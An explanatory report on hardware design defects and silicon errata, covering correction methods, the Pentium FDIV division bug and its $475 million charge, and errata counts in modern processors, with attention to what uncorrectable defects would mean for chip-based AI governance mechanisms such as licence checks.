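# Silicon errata and the cost of uncorrectable hardware design mistakes

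## What is a hardware design mistake, and when can it not be corrected?

A hardware design mistake, or design defect, is an error in the plan of a computer chip, so every chip made from that plan has it. Chip makers discover many of these errors only after sales have begun, and they publish them in lists, where each entry is called an erratum (plural errata). Intel (2025) defines errata in the list for its Core Ultra processors as "design defects or errors" that may make a processor depart from its published specification. Intel says developers must assume that all errata documented for a stepping (a numbered revision of a chip) are present on all devices of that stepping.

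A software company can fix an error by sending out a new version, but a chip's circuits are physical structures in silicon that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. Engineers have still found ways around many errata. Whether they can depends on where the error is and what the designers provided for in advance. This now matters for policy too, because several authors propose to enforce rules about artificial intelligence through functions built into chips.

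### From specification to production

*When a Patch is Not Enough* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2018), a study by researchers at two universities and Intel, describes how a chip is usually designed. Architects first define what the product should do and model its speed and power consumption on simulators. Designers then work out the internal organisation and describe the chip's logic in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which resembles a programming language. As they write, other engineers test the RTL in simulation, read it line by line, and use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the design satisfies a stated property. Software tools translate the RTL into logic gates, which become a layout of transistors and wires.

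Tape-out is the handover of the finished layout to the factory. The factory prints the chip's layers with a set of patterned plates called masks, so any change to the circuits after tape-out requires new masks. When the first chips come back, engineers begin a second round of tests on the real silicon. If they find a serious error, the company makes a respin, a corrected version manufactured with some or all of the masks replaced. The chip ships once a version, called a stepping, meets the quality requirements. If customers find problems later, the company releases a patch if it can and otherwise recalls the product.

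Errors can enter at any of these stages, since each translates the one before. *An Investigation of Hardware Security Bug Characteristics in Open-Source Projects* (2024) describes how a design's intent is translated from ordinary language into RTL and tests, all of which must have the same definition of correct behavior. The RTL mistakes that Dessouky and colleagues collected from real errata look minor: a missing case, a wrong if-else condition, flipped bits in a parameter. Arm (2025), which designs processors that other companies build into their own chips, gives an example in the errata notice for its C1-Ultra processor. The architecture requires a single register (a small storage cell) shared between the processor's secure and non-secure states. The RTL contains two copies, one for each state, so software that writes a value in one state and reads it in the other may get the wrong answer.

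The specification can also be wrong. In the MIT lecture *Hardware Bugs and Fuzzing*, Yan (2025) distinguishes between chips that do not match their specification and specifications that are mistaken or too vague to test. Her example of a mistaken specification concerns an instruction that returns control from the operating system to an ordinary program. Intel's version performs two steps in a different order from AMD's, which makes it less secure, but Intel said this was not an erratum because the processor did what Intel's manual described. Published errata lists therefore leave out some design mistakes, and a proof that a chip matches its specification would not reveal them either.

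### Design defects, manufacturing faults and wear

The division circuit in the 1994 Pentium processor relied on a table with five entries missing. Because of this design defect, every Pentium made to that design divided certain numbers wrongly. *SiliFuzz* (2021), which presents a system for finding misbehaving processors, uses the term "logic bug" for this kind of error, which is inherent to a design or a stepping. It contrasts logic bugs with electrical defects, which often affect only one core on one chip.

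A manufacturing fault is an accident in a single unit, such as a bad transistor. Factories test for these faults but miss some. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report from Google that faulty chips get past manufacturing tests at ten times the industry's target rate or more, in every type of computing chip used in data centres. (The "escapes" in their title are faulty units. From here on, "escape" has the meaning designers also give it, a design defect that testing and verification missed before production.) An owner can fix a manufacturing fault by swapping the unit for another of the same stepping, but this doesn't fix a design defect, because the replacement has it too. Manufacturing tests don't catch design defects either, because they check whether a chip matches its design, and a chip with a design defect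 does.

Wear develops later, as a processor is used. Hannaford, in *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*, traced the instability of two generations of Intel desktop processors to a circuit in the clock tree, the network that distributes the timing signal. The circuit is especially prone to ageing under high voltage and temperature. Intel issued a patch that limits voltage requests above 1.55 volts and described it as a preventative measure for processors that did not yet show symptoms. The boundary between wear and design defects is not sharp here, because every copy contains the vulnerable circuit but the damage depends on how each unit has run.

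### The possible corrections

A company that finds a design defect has up to seven ways to respond. The table lists them roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Correction | Does it reach chips already sold? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation change | On paper only | The circuit behaves as before |
| Software workaround | Yes, where the owner runs the new software | The software must be able to avoid the trigger |
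| Switch that disables the feature | Yes, if the designers included a switch | The feature is lost |
| Firmware or microcode patch | Yes, where the chip loads it | Only functions that pass through updatable code |
| Respin of the metal layers | No | Small changes only |
| Full respin | No | New masks for the transistors as well |
| Replacement | Yes, where the maker can find them | Needs a corrected chip to exist first |

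A documentation change revises the chip's specification without changing the chip. Intel's lists have a heading for "specification changes", which go into the next edition of the manual. This is reasonable when the chip's actual behaviour does no harm. It would be of little use to a regulator if a check let forbidden use through, because describing the flaw accurately in the manual would not stop that use.

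*Silicon Errata and Software Workarounds* (Deacon, 2015) explains how Linux copes with errata in Arm processors. Linux may avoid a particular sequence of code or configure the processor in a particular way, and it applies many of these workarounds as it runs, when it detects an affected processor. In Arm's C1-Ultra, for example, a protection against speculative execution (work that the processor does ahead of time on a guess) can take effect slightly late after software requests it. Arm's remedy is for the software to issue a barrier instruction immediately after the request. Such workarounds depend on the cooperation of whoever controls the software. With ordinary errata, that person wants the chip to work properly, but when the defect is in a function meant to restrain the owner, the owner would have to install the repair against their own interest.

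A chicken bit is a switch for turning off a risky feature. In one C1-Ultra erratum, an optimisation called memory renaming can make two successive reads return values in the wrong order. Setting a single bit disables the optimisation, which lets programs run correctly but slows the benchmark that Arm cites by about 0.82%.

Microcode is a layer of instructions inside a processor that it uses to carry out some of the instructions in programs. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) describes how a microcode patch works. Early in start-up, the motherboard's firmware or the operating system loads the patch into a small memory on the processor. Triggers in the patch specify points in the built-in microcode. When execution reaches one of these points, control jumps to the patch, which may, for example, clean up the input data before returning control. The memory loses its contents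 when the power goes off, so the computer must load the patch again at every start. A patch cannot affect a circuit that works without consulting microcode, unless it can intercept the instruction that activates the circuit.

The remaining options change the silicon. A chip has its transistors at the bottom and layers of metal wiring above them. Chang, Markov and Bertacco pointed out in *Reap What You Sow* (2008) that the masks for the transistors have the finest features and cost the most, so companies save money by keeping them and replacing only the masks for the wiring, which is called a metal-only respin. This works if the designers scattered spare gates across the layout beforehand. If the design has an XOR gate where it needs a NAND, new wires can disconnect the XOR and connect a spare NAND. Chang and colleagues put the spares at up to 1% of the cells in the processors of the time.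 They warned that larger changes in function need many spare cells, which can make such a fix difficult or impossible, and that even a metal-only respin takes several weeks. According to Synopsys, which sells tools for the purpose, a factory that has held back wafers before the wiring stage can finish them quickly with the corrected wiring.

A full respin can change anything, including the transistors, but it can also introduce new errors. Arm listed 72 errata for the C1-Ultra in its September 2025 notice. The later revision of the design corrected 24 and left 48 open, although some chips built from that revision may include fixes for up to six of the open ones. Two of the 72 errata occur only in the later revision, and one of those two can make the processor lock up.

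A respin cannot repair chips that have already left the factory. The last resort for those chips is to replace them with a corrected version, which usually requires a respin to produce.

Arm classifies its errata by severity, taking workarounds into account. Category A covers critical errors with no workaround, or only one with a heavy impact. Category B covers significant errors, and critical ones with an acceptable workaround. Category C covers minor errors. A and B each have a "rare" variant, for errors that Arm expects to be rare in most systems and applications. The C1-Ultra had none in category A, 19 in B and 53 in C. Deacon notes that a software workaround can occasionally move an erratum from A to C. The scale helps software developers decide what to worry about, but it does not translate directly to governance, because "rare" refers to ordinary use and someone trying to defeat a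 check may be able to create the rare conditions on purpose.

### Governance mechanisms in fixed circuits

A governance mechanism is a chip function that enforces or reports compliance with a rule. For example, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a security module that blocks an AI chip unless it has a valid operating licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. In the version that *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes, each licence covers a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until the operator obtains another. A mechanism is hardwired if it sits in circuits or in mask ROM, a memory whose contents are fixed during manufacture. No update can change a hardwired mechanism, which prevents the owner from tampering with it that way but also prevents the manufacturer from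 repairing it. A defect can cause a false denial, in which the chip blocks use that the rule allows and the owner bears the loss. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects to hardwired kill switches as "a permanent flaw beyond user control". A defect can also cause a false permit, in which the chip allows use that the rule forbids. The regulator bears that loss and may not hear of it, since the owner has no reason to complain. Regulators may soon rely on functions of this general kind. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the proposed Chip Security Act would have the US Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, though these functions need not be hardwired.

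### When a defect is uncorrectable

A design defect is uncorrectable if nothing short of replacing the chip restores the specified behaviour. This definition applies to chips already made, so a defect fixed in next year's production can still be uncorrectable in this year's chips. Chips are judged against the specification in force when the maker sold them, because otherwise a company could correct any defect by editing the manual. If that specification was itself mistaken, they are judged against what it should have required.

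A wrong constant in mask ROM can make a chip impossible to fix without replacing it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes hardwiring the regulator's public key, which the chip uses to check whether a licence is genuine. If one digit is wrong, the chip rejects every genuine licence, because the key no longer matches the private key the regulator signs with. The signature scheme makes it infeasible to work out a private key that fits the wrong number, so every chip of that stepping is unusable and must be replaced. Replacement is less obviously necessary if the wrong constant is a key that somebody holds, such as a test key that the engineers forgot to change before tape-out. The regulator could then sign licences with the test key and the chips would work, but anyone else with a copy of that key could sign licences too. Only replacing the chips would ensure that they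 run solely with the regulator's permission.

The same mistake in updatable firmware is correctable. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) puts the regulator's public key in the firmware file, which the manufacturer signs to prevent alteration. If the key is wrong, the manufacturer can sign and distribute a new file with the right one. This assumes that the part of the chip that checks and loads firmware is sound. If that part is in mask ROM, a defect there can make the firmware impossible to correct too. A correctable defect may also go uncorrected, because an owner who benefits from false permits has little reason to install the update. CNAS proposes that the security module block any chip whose firmware is out of date.

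Turning off a faulty feature corrects the defect only if the specification does not require that feature. A fault in Arm's memory renaming can be corrected this way, because the specification requires correct results whether or not the processor uses that shortcut to reach them. If the specification requires the feature itself, disabling it stops the errors but leaves the buyer without something they were promised. The defect is then uncorrectable, even though it may now be harmless. A licence check is one such feature. If it wrongly blocks licensed chips and the manufacturer turns it off, those chips run again, but chips can now also run without a licence.

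## What went wrong with the Pentium's division, and why did it cost $475 million?

Intel introduced the Pentium processor in 1993 with a design defect in the circuit that divides floating-point numbers, which are stored as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. For a few inputs, the circuit gave a wrong answer without signaling an error. Engineers call the defect the FDIV bug, after the instruction that programs use for these divisions. Intel could not patch it because the Pentium kept its microcode in ROM, and Intel only added patchable microcode with the Pentium Pro in 1995. New software could avoid the faulty divisions, but older programs would keep making them until somebody replaced the chip. In December 1994, Intel offered every owner a replacement and set aside $475 million.

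### How the Pentium divided

Intel's previous processor, the 486, did division one binary digit of the answer at a time. For the Pentium, Intel chose a faster method called SRT division, named after Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher, who each invented it in the late 1950s. The Pentium's version worked in base 4 (radix 4), so each step produced two binary digits.

In ordinary long division, you guess a digit of the answer, multiply the divisor by it and subtract. You then use what is left, called the partial remainder, to work out the next digit. If you guess too high, you have to go back. SRT division avoids this by allowing negative digits. In decimal, someone who guesses 3 as the first digit of 29 can follow it with −1, since 3 tens minus 1 is 29. The Pentium uses the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, which are easy for a circuit to multiply by because doubling a binary number only means shifting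 it one place.

If *p* is the partial remainder, *d* the divisor and *q* the chosen digit, each step computes

new *p* = 4 × (*p* − *q* × *d*)

The Pentium repeats this 34 times for each division. The method works only while the remainder is small enough for the available digits to keep it bounded. If *p* is *B* times the divisor and the circuit picks its largest digit, 2, the next remainder is 4 × (*B* − 2) times the divisor. That is no larger than *B* times the divisor only if *B* is at most 8/3. Above 8/3, the remainder grows at every step, whichever digits the circuit picks.

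Likewise, a digit *q* is safe whenever *p*/*d* is within 2/3 of it, because four times 2/3 is 8/3. The safe ranges overlap, so when *p*/*d* is between 4/3 and 5/3, the circuit can pick either 1 or 2. This overlap lets the circuit choose a digit from rough values of *p* and *d*, and the Pentium uses a lookup table to do so. The first four binary places of the divisor select one of 16 columns, and seven bits of the remainder select one of 128 rows, each covering a range of 1/8. The table therefore has 2,048 cells. Many of them lie beyond the 8/3 bound, where no remainder should fall, and Intel filled these with 0.

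### The wrong boundary

In *Intel's $475 million error*, Ken Shirriff located the defect on the chip. He removed the metal layers from a faulty Pentium and a corrected one, read the transistor patterns under a microscope and reconstructed each chip's lookup table. The table is stored in a programmable logic array, a grid of transistors that holds rules instead of individual cells. One rule can fill a rectangle of cells, so the faulty chip needed only 112 rules.

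The defect comes from a shortcut in how the Pentium stores the remainder. Addition is slow when a carry has to pass through more than 60 binary places, so the circuit keeps the remainder in carry-save form, as two numbers, a sum and a set of carries not yet added in. To find a row in the table, a small adder combines only the top seven bits of each number, which can lose a carry from the lower bits. In decimal, 2.7 + 1.6 is 4.3, but dropping the decimals first gives 2 + 1 = 3. A lookup in the Pentium can therefore land one cell, or 1/8, too low.

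This is harmless if the table allows for it. A cell that holds 1 may now receive remainders 1/8 higher than its row suggests, so the line above which 1 is unsafe has to come down by 1/8. The top line of the table, at 8*d*/3, has to stay where it is because it marks the largest remainder that can occur, and the remainder can still be that large when the lookup is exact. In the Pentium, this line came down by 1/8 with the others. Shirriff found that 16 cells hold 0 instead of 2 as a result, though divisions can reach only five of them.

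In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (2005), a computer scientist at Stanford, had suspected the same mistake from the wrong answers alone. He built on a model by Tim Coe, an engineer who designed floating-point circuits at another company and had worked out the Pentium's method from its failures. The 11 harmless cells never affect an answer, so nobody could have found them by studying wrong answers. Pratt also followed Coe in assuming that the table had six columns, but Shirriff's photographs show that it did not.

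### A division that fails

Coe found the standard example, 4195835 ÷ 3145727. The chip first scales both numbers by powers of two to between 1 and 2, which gives 1.000365 and 1.4999995. It then divides them in the following steps.

| Step | Partial remainder | Remainder ÷ divisor | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0004 | 0.6669 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.9985 | −1.3324 | −1 |
| 3 | −1.9942 | −1.3294 | −1 |
| 4 | −1.9766 | −1.3177 | −1 |
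| 5 | −1.9065 | −1.2710 | −1 |
| 6 | −1.6259 | −1.0839 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.5036 | −0.3357 | 0 |
| 8 | −2.0143 | −1.3429 | −2 |
| 9 | 3.9427 | 2.6285 | 0 instead of 2 |

Each of the first six steps has only one safe digit. At step 8, both −1 and −2 are safe. An exact lookup would give −1 and the division would be correct, but a lookup one cell too low gives −2. The remainder at step 9 is then 3.9427. (Choosing −1 at step 7 and 2 at step 8 would produce the same remainder, but also requires a low lookup.) For this divisor, the true top line is at 4 and the Pentium's is at 3.875, so the remainder falls between them.

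Because the cell holds 0, the circuit subtracts nothing and multiplies by 4, which gives 15.77. The register can only hold values from −8 to 8, so 15.77 wraps around to 15.77 − 16, or −0.23. The correct value is 3.77, so the remainder is now exactly 4 too low, and the later steps continue from this error. By step 9 the circuit has multiplied by 4 eight times, so an error of 4 there equals 4 ÷ 4⁸, or 1/16,384, on the scale of the starting value. In the original number, that is an error of 256.

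When dividing 4195835 by 3145727, the faulty Pentium returns 1.33373907 instead of 1.33382045, as if it had divided 4195579. The relative error is about 0.006% and first appears in the fifth significant digit. Anyone with a spreadsheet could check this. In *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, published in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report in December 1994, Gwennap told readers to do this division and multiply the result by 3145727. A sound chip returned 4195835 and a faulty one 4195579.

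### Three accounts of the cause

Intel explained the flaw in a 31-page white paper, Sharangpani and Barton (1994), *Statistical analysis of floating point flaw in the Pentium processor*. According to the paper, engineers had calculated the table correctly, but an error in the script that loaded it into the logic array left out a few entries.

Shirriff does not believe that a copying error caused the flaw, because such an error would be unlikely to remove exactly the cells between two parallel lines. Calculating the boundary from the wrong line would remove just those cells. He suspects that Intel's statement was technically true but misleading, because the "script" may have been the program that generated the table and contained the mathematical error.

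Robert Colwell, who led the design of the Pentium Pro, gave a third account in his book *The Pentium Chronicles*. He wrote that the Pentium had originally used the 486's table. Shortly before release, managers pressed the engineers to save space, and the engineers shrank the table after proving that the smaller one would work. The proof was wrong, but the testers trusted it, so they didn't test the change thoroughly. Shirriff objects that the 486 divided by a different method and had no such table. The faulty array also had eight unused rows, which anyone trying to save space could have removed. Shirriff thinks Colwell heard the story second-hand, because he worked in Oregon and the Pentium team worked in California.

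These objections rule out the 486 table and make the attempt to save space unlikely, but they don't rule out a faulty proof. *The Pentium Problem*, an online account, mentions a simpler version in which somebody wrongly proved that the chip would never use the missing entries. That would fit Shirriff's photographs, since whoever drew the top line too low must have believed, with or without a written proof, that no remainder could land above it. The transistors can't show how the engineers arrived at the table's contents.

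Shirriff found that Intel fixed the table by filling every unused cell at the top and bottom with 2, so no lookup could hit an empty cell by mistake. Newspapers had reported that Intel added only the missing entries. The fix also removed the table's jagged boundary, which had needed many separate rules, and cut the number of rules from 112 to 74. Gwennap reported that the fix needed only a change to a metal mask. This seems inconsistent with the corrected chip that Shirriff examined, where the transistors are in different places.

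### Why testing missed it

Shirriff estimates that 16 missing cells might have been expected to corrupt about one division in 1,000, which Intel would have noticed quickly. But where either of two digits would be safe, the Pentium's table usually gives the larger, which happens to move the remainder away from the edge of the table. Only an unlucky run of low lookups can bring it back to one of the five harmful cells.

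The divisor has to be unusual too. Edelman (1997) gave a new proof of Coe and Tang's result that every divisor at risk has ones in all six of its fifth to tenth binary places. The divisor's first four places must also match one of the five faulty columns. About one random divisor in 200 meets both conditions, and with such a divisor only about one random dividend in 40 million triggers the error. Overall, about one random division in 9 billion goes wrong, so a test of a billion random divisions would have had an 11% chance of finding the defect.

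The error was so rare that Intel could reasonably have missed it before tape-out, when engineers test a simulated chip that runs far more slowly than a real one. Missing it afterwards is harder to excuse. By Pratt's figures, a finished Pentium doing only random divisions would make an error every 75 minutes on average, so running one for a few days and checking its answers on another machine would almost certainly have exposed the defect before Intel had sold many chips.

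The Pentium had a circuit for testing this table. It stepped through the entries in a scrambled order and combined the outputs into a checksum, which would be wrong if a transistor had failed. Every Pentium with the division flaw could still pass, because the table held the values Intel intended.

Pratt drew two conclusions for engineers. The first concerns the common goal of testing every part of a design at least once. Engineers cannot write a test for a part that no input can reach, so they leave out any part they believe is unreachable. If they are wrong, their tests will miss that part, however thorough they are otherwise. Random tests have a better chance of reaching it because they don't depend on what the engineers believe.

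Pratt's second conclusion is that checking a proof by hand has "negative value". People make mistakes in long proofs, but a finished proof reassures them, so they see little point in having a computer check it. His evidence for this is weaker than for his first conclusion, because it applies to the Pentium only if Intel's engineers had relied on such a proof, and the most detailed source for that is Colwell's doubtful account. If Intel's explanation is right, the more basic lesson is that somebody should have compared the finished array with the calculated table. Intel later adopted computer-checked proofs for its arithmetic circuits.

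### 27,000 years or 24 days

Intel estimated that the defect would cause an error for a typical spreadsheet user once in 27,000 years, while IBM Research (1994) estimated once in 24 days. The two companies did not dispute how the chip behaved.

| | Intel | IBM | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a division goes wrong | 1 in 9 billion | 1 in 100 million | 90 |
| Divisions per user per day | 1,000 | 4.2 million | 4,200 |
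| Average time between errors | 27,000 years | 24 days | about 400,000 |

(One error in 9 billion divisions, at 1,000 a day, actually works out at about 25,000 years.)

Intel assumed that every pattern of bits was equally likely to appear in a division. IBM replied that people calculate with short decimals, which computers store inexactly. For example, 3 is a safe divisor, but a computer calculates 4.1 − 1.1 as very slightly less than 3, and in binary that result contains the long run of ones that the error requires. IBM's researchers added, subtracted, multiplied and divided simple decimal numbers and found that between one result in 3,000 and one in 250 was a dangerous divisor. They took one in 1,000 as typical, whereas random bits would have produced a dangerous divisor, by the same definition, only once in 13 billion. They estimated that one dividend in 100,000 would fail with a dangerous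 divisor, which gives one error in 100 million divisions. In one of their examples, the error changed a contractor's annual pay after tax from $43,690.67 to $43,690.53.

The choice of inputs accounts for only a factor of 90. Most of the gap comes from the number of divisions. IBM assumed that a user spends 15 minutes a day recalculating spreadsheets, at about 4,700 divisions a second. Gwennap called the reasoning "transparently fallacious". Most spreadsheets recalculate in a fraction of a second and mostly repeat earlier divisions, which adds no new risk because the same two numbers always give the same answer. He also pointed out that IBM sold a competing processor and had ignored whole numbers, which are common in practice and safe as divisors.

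Gwennap was right about the divisions, and IBM's 24 days is not credible for an ordinary user. But IBM was partly right about inputs, and other researchers found error rates much higher than IBM's. Pratt started with a database containing only the number 1 and had a program combine its entries at random. The first 50 million divisions produced 12 errors, or about one in 4 million. Some of these spread to later results, and errors made much earlier once caused a burst of about 1,700 wrong numbers. Coe estimated a rate of one in 200,000 for divisors just below certain whole numbers, such as 2.9999995. Pratt also took whole numbers up to 100, subtracted a millionth from each and divided them by one another. About one in 400 of these divisions had an error of at least one part in a million.

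Shirriff considers such inputs contrived, and they may be for a spreadsheet user. But they show that the defect's error rate depends on the numbers being divided. Someone who wants an error can get one every time by using Coe's two numbers, and in the case of a governance mechanism, the chip's owner could be the one who wants it.

Intel's estimate was also for only one user. Gwennap thought that Intel had shipped 4 to 5 million faulty Pentiums. If each did 1,000 random divisions a day, together they would make about one error every two days.

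### From discovery to the offer to replace every chip

Intel found the defect itself in the spring or summer of 1994. Sources differ on who found it and when, and Shirriff suspects that people there discovered it more than once. Intel judged the defect too trivial to count as an erratum. The company prepared a corrected version of the chip without telling customers and went on selling the faulty one.

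Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was using several computers to add up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two). According to *Intel*, a history of the company's chips in this period, he noticed on 13 June that his new Pentiums were giving inconsistent results. It took him until October to rule out other causes. Three different Pentiums miscalculated 1 ÷ 824633702441, which his older machines got right. Intel's technical support dismissed his report, so at the end of October he emailed about a dozen magazines and individuals. One recipient forwarded the email, and it soon appeared on a public forum.

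On 7 November the trade journal Electronic Engineering Times reported the defect. Intel told the journal that it had already corrected the latest chips and would replace faulty ones for concerned customers. In practice, callers had to explain why they needed accurate division. Intel sent new chips to those doing heavy floating-point work, with a $400 deposit to ensure they returned the old chip, and tried to talk the others out of a replacement. Gwennap reported that Intel would eventually give a new chip to anyone who insisted, but Shirriff writes that customers who failed to convince an Intel engineer got nothing.

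CNN covered the story on 22 November. Intel published a white paper on 30 November, and on 12 December IBM stopped shipping computers with Pentiums. A week later Intel gave in and offered replacements on request. Shirriff dates the announcement to 19 December, but the press release attached to Intel's *Form 8-K* (1994), a notice to the US securities regulator, is dated 20 December. The release also announced a "material (as yet unspecified) charge against earnings", which Intel put at $475 million on 17 January 1995.

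Gwennap expected corrected chips to arrive in volume in January 1995, more than six months after Intel discovered the flaw. Because of this delay, almost every Pentium sold in 1994 was faulty.

### What the $475 million paid for

In its annual report for 1994, Intel described the $475 million as a charge for "replacement costs, replacement material and inventory writedown". Part of the charge therefore covered faulty chips that Intel still had in stock and could no longer sell, although people often describe the $475 million as the cost of the recall. Intel didn't say how large that part was. A year later, Intel repeated the $475 million figure and mentioned the writedown again as a reason its inventory had been unusually low at the end of 1994.

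The figure was also a forecast. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel Takes $475-Million Earnings Hit* (1995) reported that Intel had deliberately estimated high to avoid taking a second charge, and that the final cost would depend on how many customers asked for a new chip. The $475 million was before tax. The Moscow Times' *'Minor' Chip Flaw* put the effect on earnings at 70 cents a share, which comes to about $300 million after tax. The charge reduced Intel's pre-tax profit for the year by about 12%, and the company still made $2.3 billion after tax. The charge did not cover the lawsuits that customers had brought in several states, accusing Intel of selling faulty processors without disclosing the defect. Intel told its shareholders that it did not expect the cases to do it serious harm.

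Intel's 1994 accounts do not give the share of chips that customers returned, and Paul Otellini, then Intel's head of sales, declined to give it when he presented the results. Gwennap estimated that each replacement would cost Intel $250, with $150 for manufacturing and $100 for shipping and service. At that price, the $475 million charge would have paid for 1.9 million replacements, or 38% to 48% of the 4 to 5 million chips he thought were in use. Intel's annual report suggests that more were in use, since it says the company met its goal of shipping 6 to 7 million Pentiums, and 1.9 million is about 30% of that. If Gwennap's estimate was right, Intel must have budgeted for fewer than 1.9 million returns, because part of the charge covered inventory. Actual returns could have been much lower still.

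It is harder to say how much of the cost was due to the defect and how much to the way Intel handled it. Gwennap expected the first replacement programme, which screened callers, to cost less than $10 million, and replacing every chip to cost more than $1 billion. By his estimates, if customers had accepted the first programme, Intel would have paid a small fraction of the $475 million, plus the expense of correcting the design. The writedown would probably have been smaller too. Gwennap expected shops to go on selling computers with the old chips into the spring, but this became much less attractive once every buyer could demand a replacement.

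Shirriff thinks the affair might have ended quietly in November if Intel had not restricted replacements. That seems likely, since the anger he describes was largely about being refused. An open offer then would still have cost money, but nobody knows how many people would have accepted it, and most had little practical reason to. Shirriff found no convincing case of anyone other than Nicely noticing the defect in real work, and he considers replacing the chips a huge expense for very little benefit. Ken Shoemaker, a Pentium engineer, suggested to him that the outcry grew because the error was so easy to reproduce. Intel could hardly persuade customers that they would never see the error when they could produce it on their own computers in a few seconds.

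Intel could not repair a defective chip, so correcting each one cost as much as replacing it. The number of chips in use had grown while Intel kept quiet about the problem and continued selling them, and its first policy probably increased the share of owners who wanted a replacement. In its *Form 10-K* (1995), the annual report to the regulator, Intel told investors that despite rigorous testing it could not guarantee that "any particular design will be flawless".

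## How often do chips contain design errors, before and after they are sold?

In 1995, the year after the Pentium's division bug became public, Intel began publishing monthly lists of errors in its processors. Gwennap reported in *Pentium Pro Debuts with Few Bugs* that Intel had added 42 errata to the Pentium's list between March and November, and that the chips on sale still contained 22 that Intel meant to fix. He thought only a handful could affect an ordinary user.

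Lists like Intel's cover only chips on sale. For chips still in development, the main source is a survey of engineers about how many versions they made before the chip was ready for production.

### One errata list, entry by entry

AMD (2025) lists 45 errata for one version of the EPYC 9005, a server processor. For each one, AMD describes the trigger and the effect, suggests a workaround if it has one, and says whether it plans a fix. The table shows seven of them.

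| Erratum | Trigger | Effect | Workaround | Fix planned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1502 | Software stops a timer | The timer can run on for 1.6 microseconds | Wait 1.7 microseconds before reading it | No |
| 1560 | The computer has a certain kind of add-on device and a power-saving state is on | The device or the computer may hang | Turn off the power-saving state | No |
| 1566 | A program adds to or subtracts from the stack pointer, a register that programs use constantly | Wrong results and unpredictable behaviour | "System software may contain the workaround" | No |
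| 1569 | Software uses a certain performance counter | The counter is wrong in unpredictable ways | None | No |
| 1596 | Two messages arrive back to back on a control bus | The earlier message may be lost | None, but software can confirm each message before sending the next | Yes |
| 1608 | Software gives a memory address that does not fit the page size | A security instruction accepts the address | None | No |
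| 1625 | Unspecified timing, with multithreading on, during a faulty floating-point load | The processor may hang | "System software may contain the workaround" | No |

AMD plans to fix only three of the 45 errata. Intel left a smaller share unfixed in the Pentium Pro, which it launched in 1995 with 30 errata. It had already fixed 10 of them in the then-current stepping and planned to fix nine more.

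AMD lists the workaround for 22 of the EPYC errata as "None". For six more, AMD has no workaround but offers advice, such as keeping a bus below a certain speed. Ten have a specific workaround. For the other seven, AMD says only that system software may contain one, so a reader can't tell what it does or whether a particular computer has it.

Those seven include several of the most serious errors in the list, which can make the processor hang, lose an interrupt or behave unpredictably. Of the 22 errata with no workaround, 16 affect only performance measurements or error logs. AMD seems to have concentrated on the errors that stop programs from working, and it relies on updatable software to avoid them. The designers of a hardwired governance mechanism would not have that option.

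Of the 45 errata, 13 concern performance measurement and nine concern error reporting. About half of the known errors therefore give software wrong information about the processor without affecting its calculations. This matters for licences that cover a set amount of computation, because the chip has to count the computations it performs. AMD can tolerate a faulty performance counter because programs still get the right answers, but a regulator who relied on the count could not. Engineers would presumably test a licence meter more thoroughly than an ordinary performance counter, so its error rate need not be as high.

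Erratum 1608 is even closer to a failed licence check. It affects instructions that help protect a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares the processor with others) from the software that runs it. One of these instructions should reject an address that does not fit the page size, but it accepts the address and reports success. Little harm results, because a later instruction detects the problem and returns control to the supervising software. A licence check that accepted an invalid input in this way would issue a false permit if the chip had no second check.

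### Counts over thirty years

Sarangi, Narayanasamy and colleagues (2007) wrote in *Patching Processor Design Errors with Programmable Hardware* that almost every modern processor has tens or even hundreds of design errors that its maker discovers after shipment. Their own counts fit this, as does the figure for Intel's Core 2 Duo in *SPECS* (Hicks, Sturton and colleagues, 2015). AMD's guide (2022) to the EPYC generation before the 9005 had grown to 66 errata by its November 2025 revision. The table lists these figures alongside those from the Pentium lists and Arm's notice for the C1-Ultra.

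| Processor | Date of list | Errata | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium | 1995 | 80, judging by the numbering | Gwennap |
| Pentium Pro | 1995 | 30 | Gwennap |
| Athlon 64 and Opteron | 2005 | 63 | Sarangi and colleagues |
| Pentium 4 | 2005 | 109 | Sarangi and colleagues |
| Core 2 Duo | By 2015 | 129 | Hicks and colleagues |
| EPYC 9005 | July 2025 | 45 | AMD |
| C1-Ultra | September 2025 | 72 | Arm |
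| EPYC 9004 | November 2025 | 66 | AMD |

The EPYC processors have thousands of times as many transistors as the Pentium, yet their lists are shorter. The lists differ too much in scope and age to show that designers now make fewer mistakes. The Pentium figure includes 27 errata that matter only in computers with more than one processor, and the C1-Ultra is a single processor core, whereas an EPYC is a complete chip. Lists also grow with age. AMD first published the EPYC 9005 list in January 2025 and had added 19 errata by July. The counts are still evidence that, for three decades, processors from several companies have gone on sale with dozens of design defects.

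A third of the known errors in the EPYC 9005 were carried over from an older processor, the EPYC 9004. Of the 45 errata in the 9005, 13 have the same numbers as errata in the 9004, and two more have the same titles under different numbers.

*RemembERR*, a database of public errata for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022, contains 2,563 entries, which cover 1,128 distinct errata once duplicates are merged. Intel's 2,057 entries cover 743 distinct errata, and AMD's 506 cover 385. Some errors persisted across 11 generations of processors. Companies reuse circuits from one generation to the next, and they may have little reason to fix an error that is harmless or has a good workaround. If chipmakers reused a governance mechanism in this way, engineers would have years to find its defects, but each defect would also spread to more chips in the meantime.

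### What it takes to trigger an erratum

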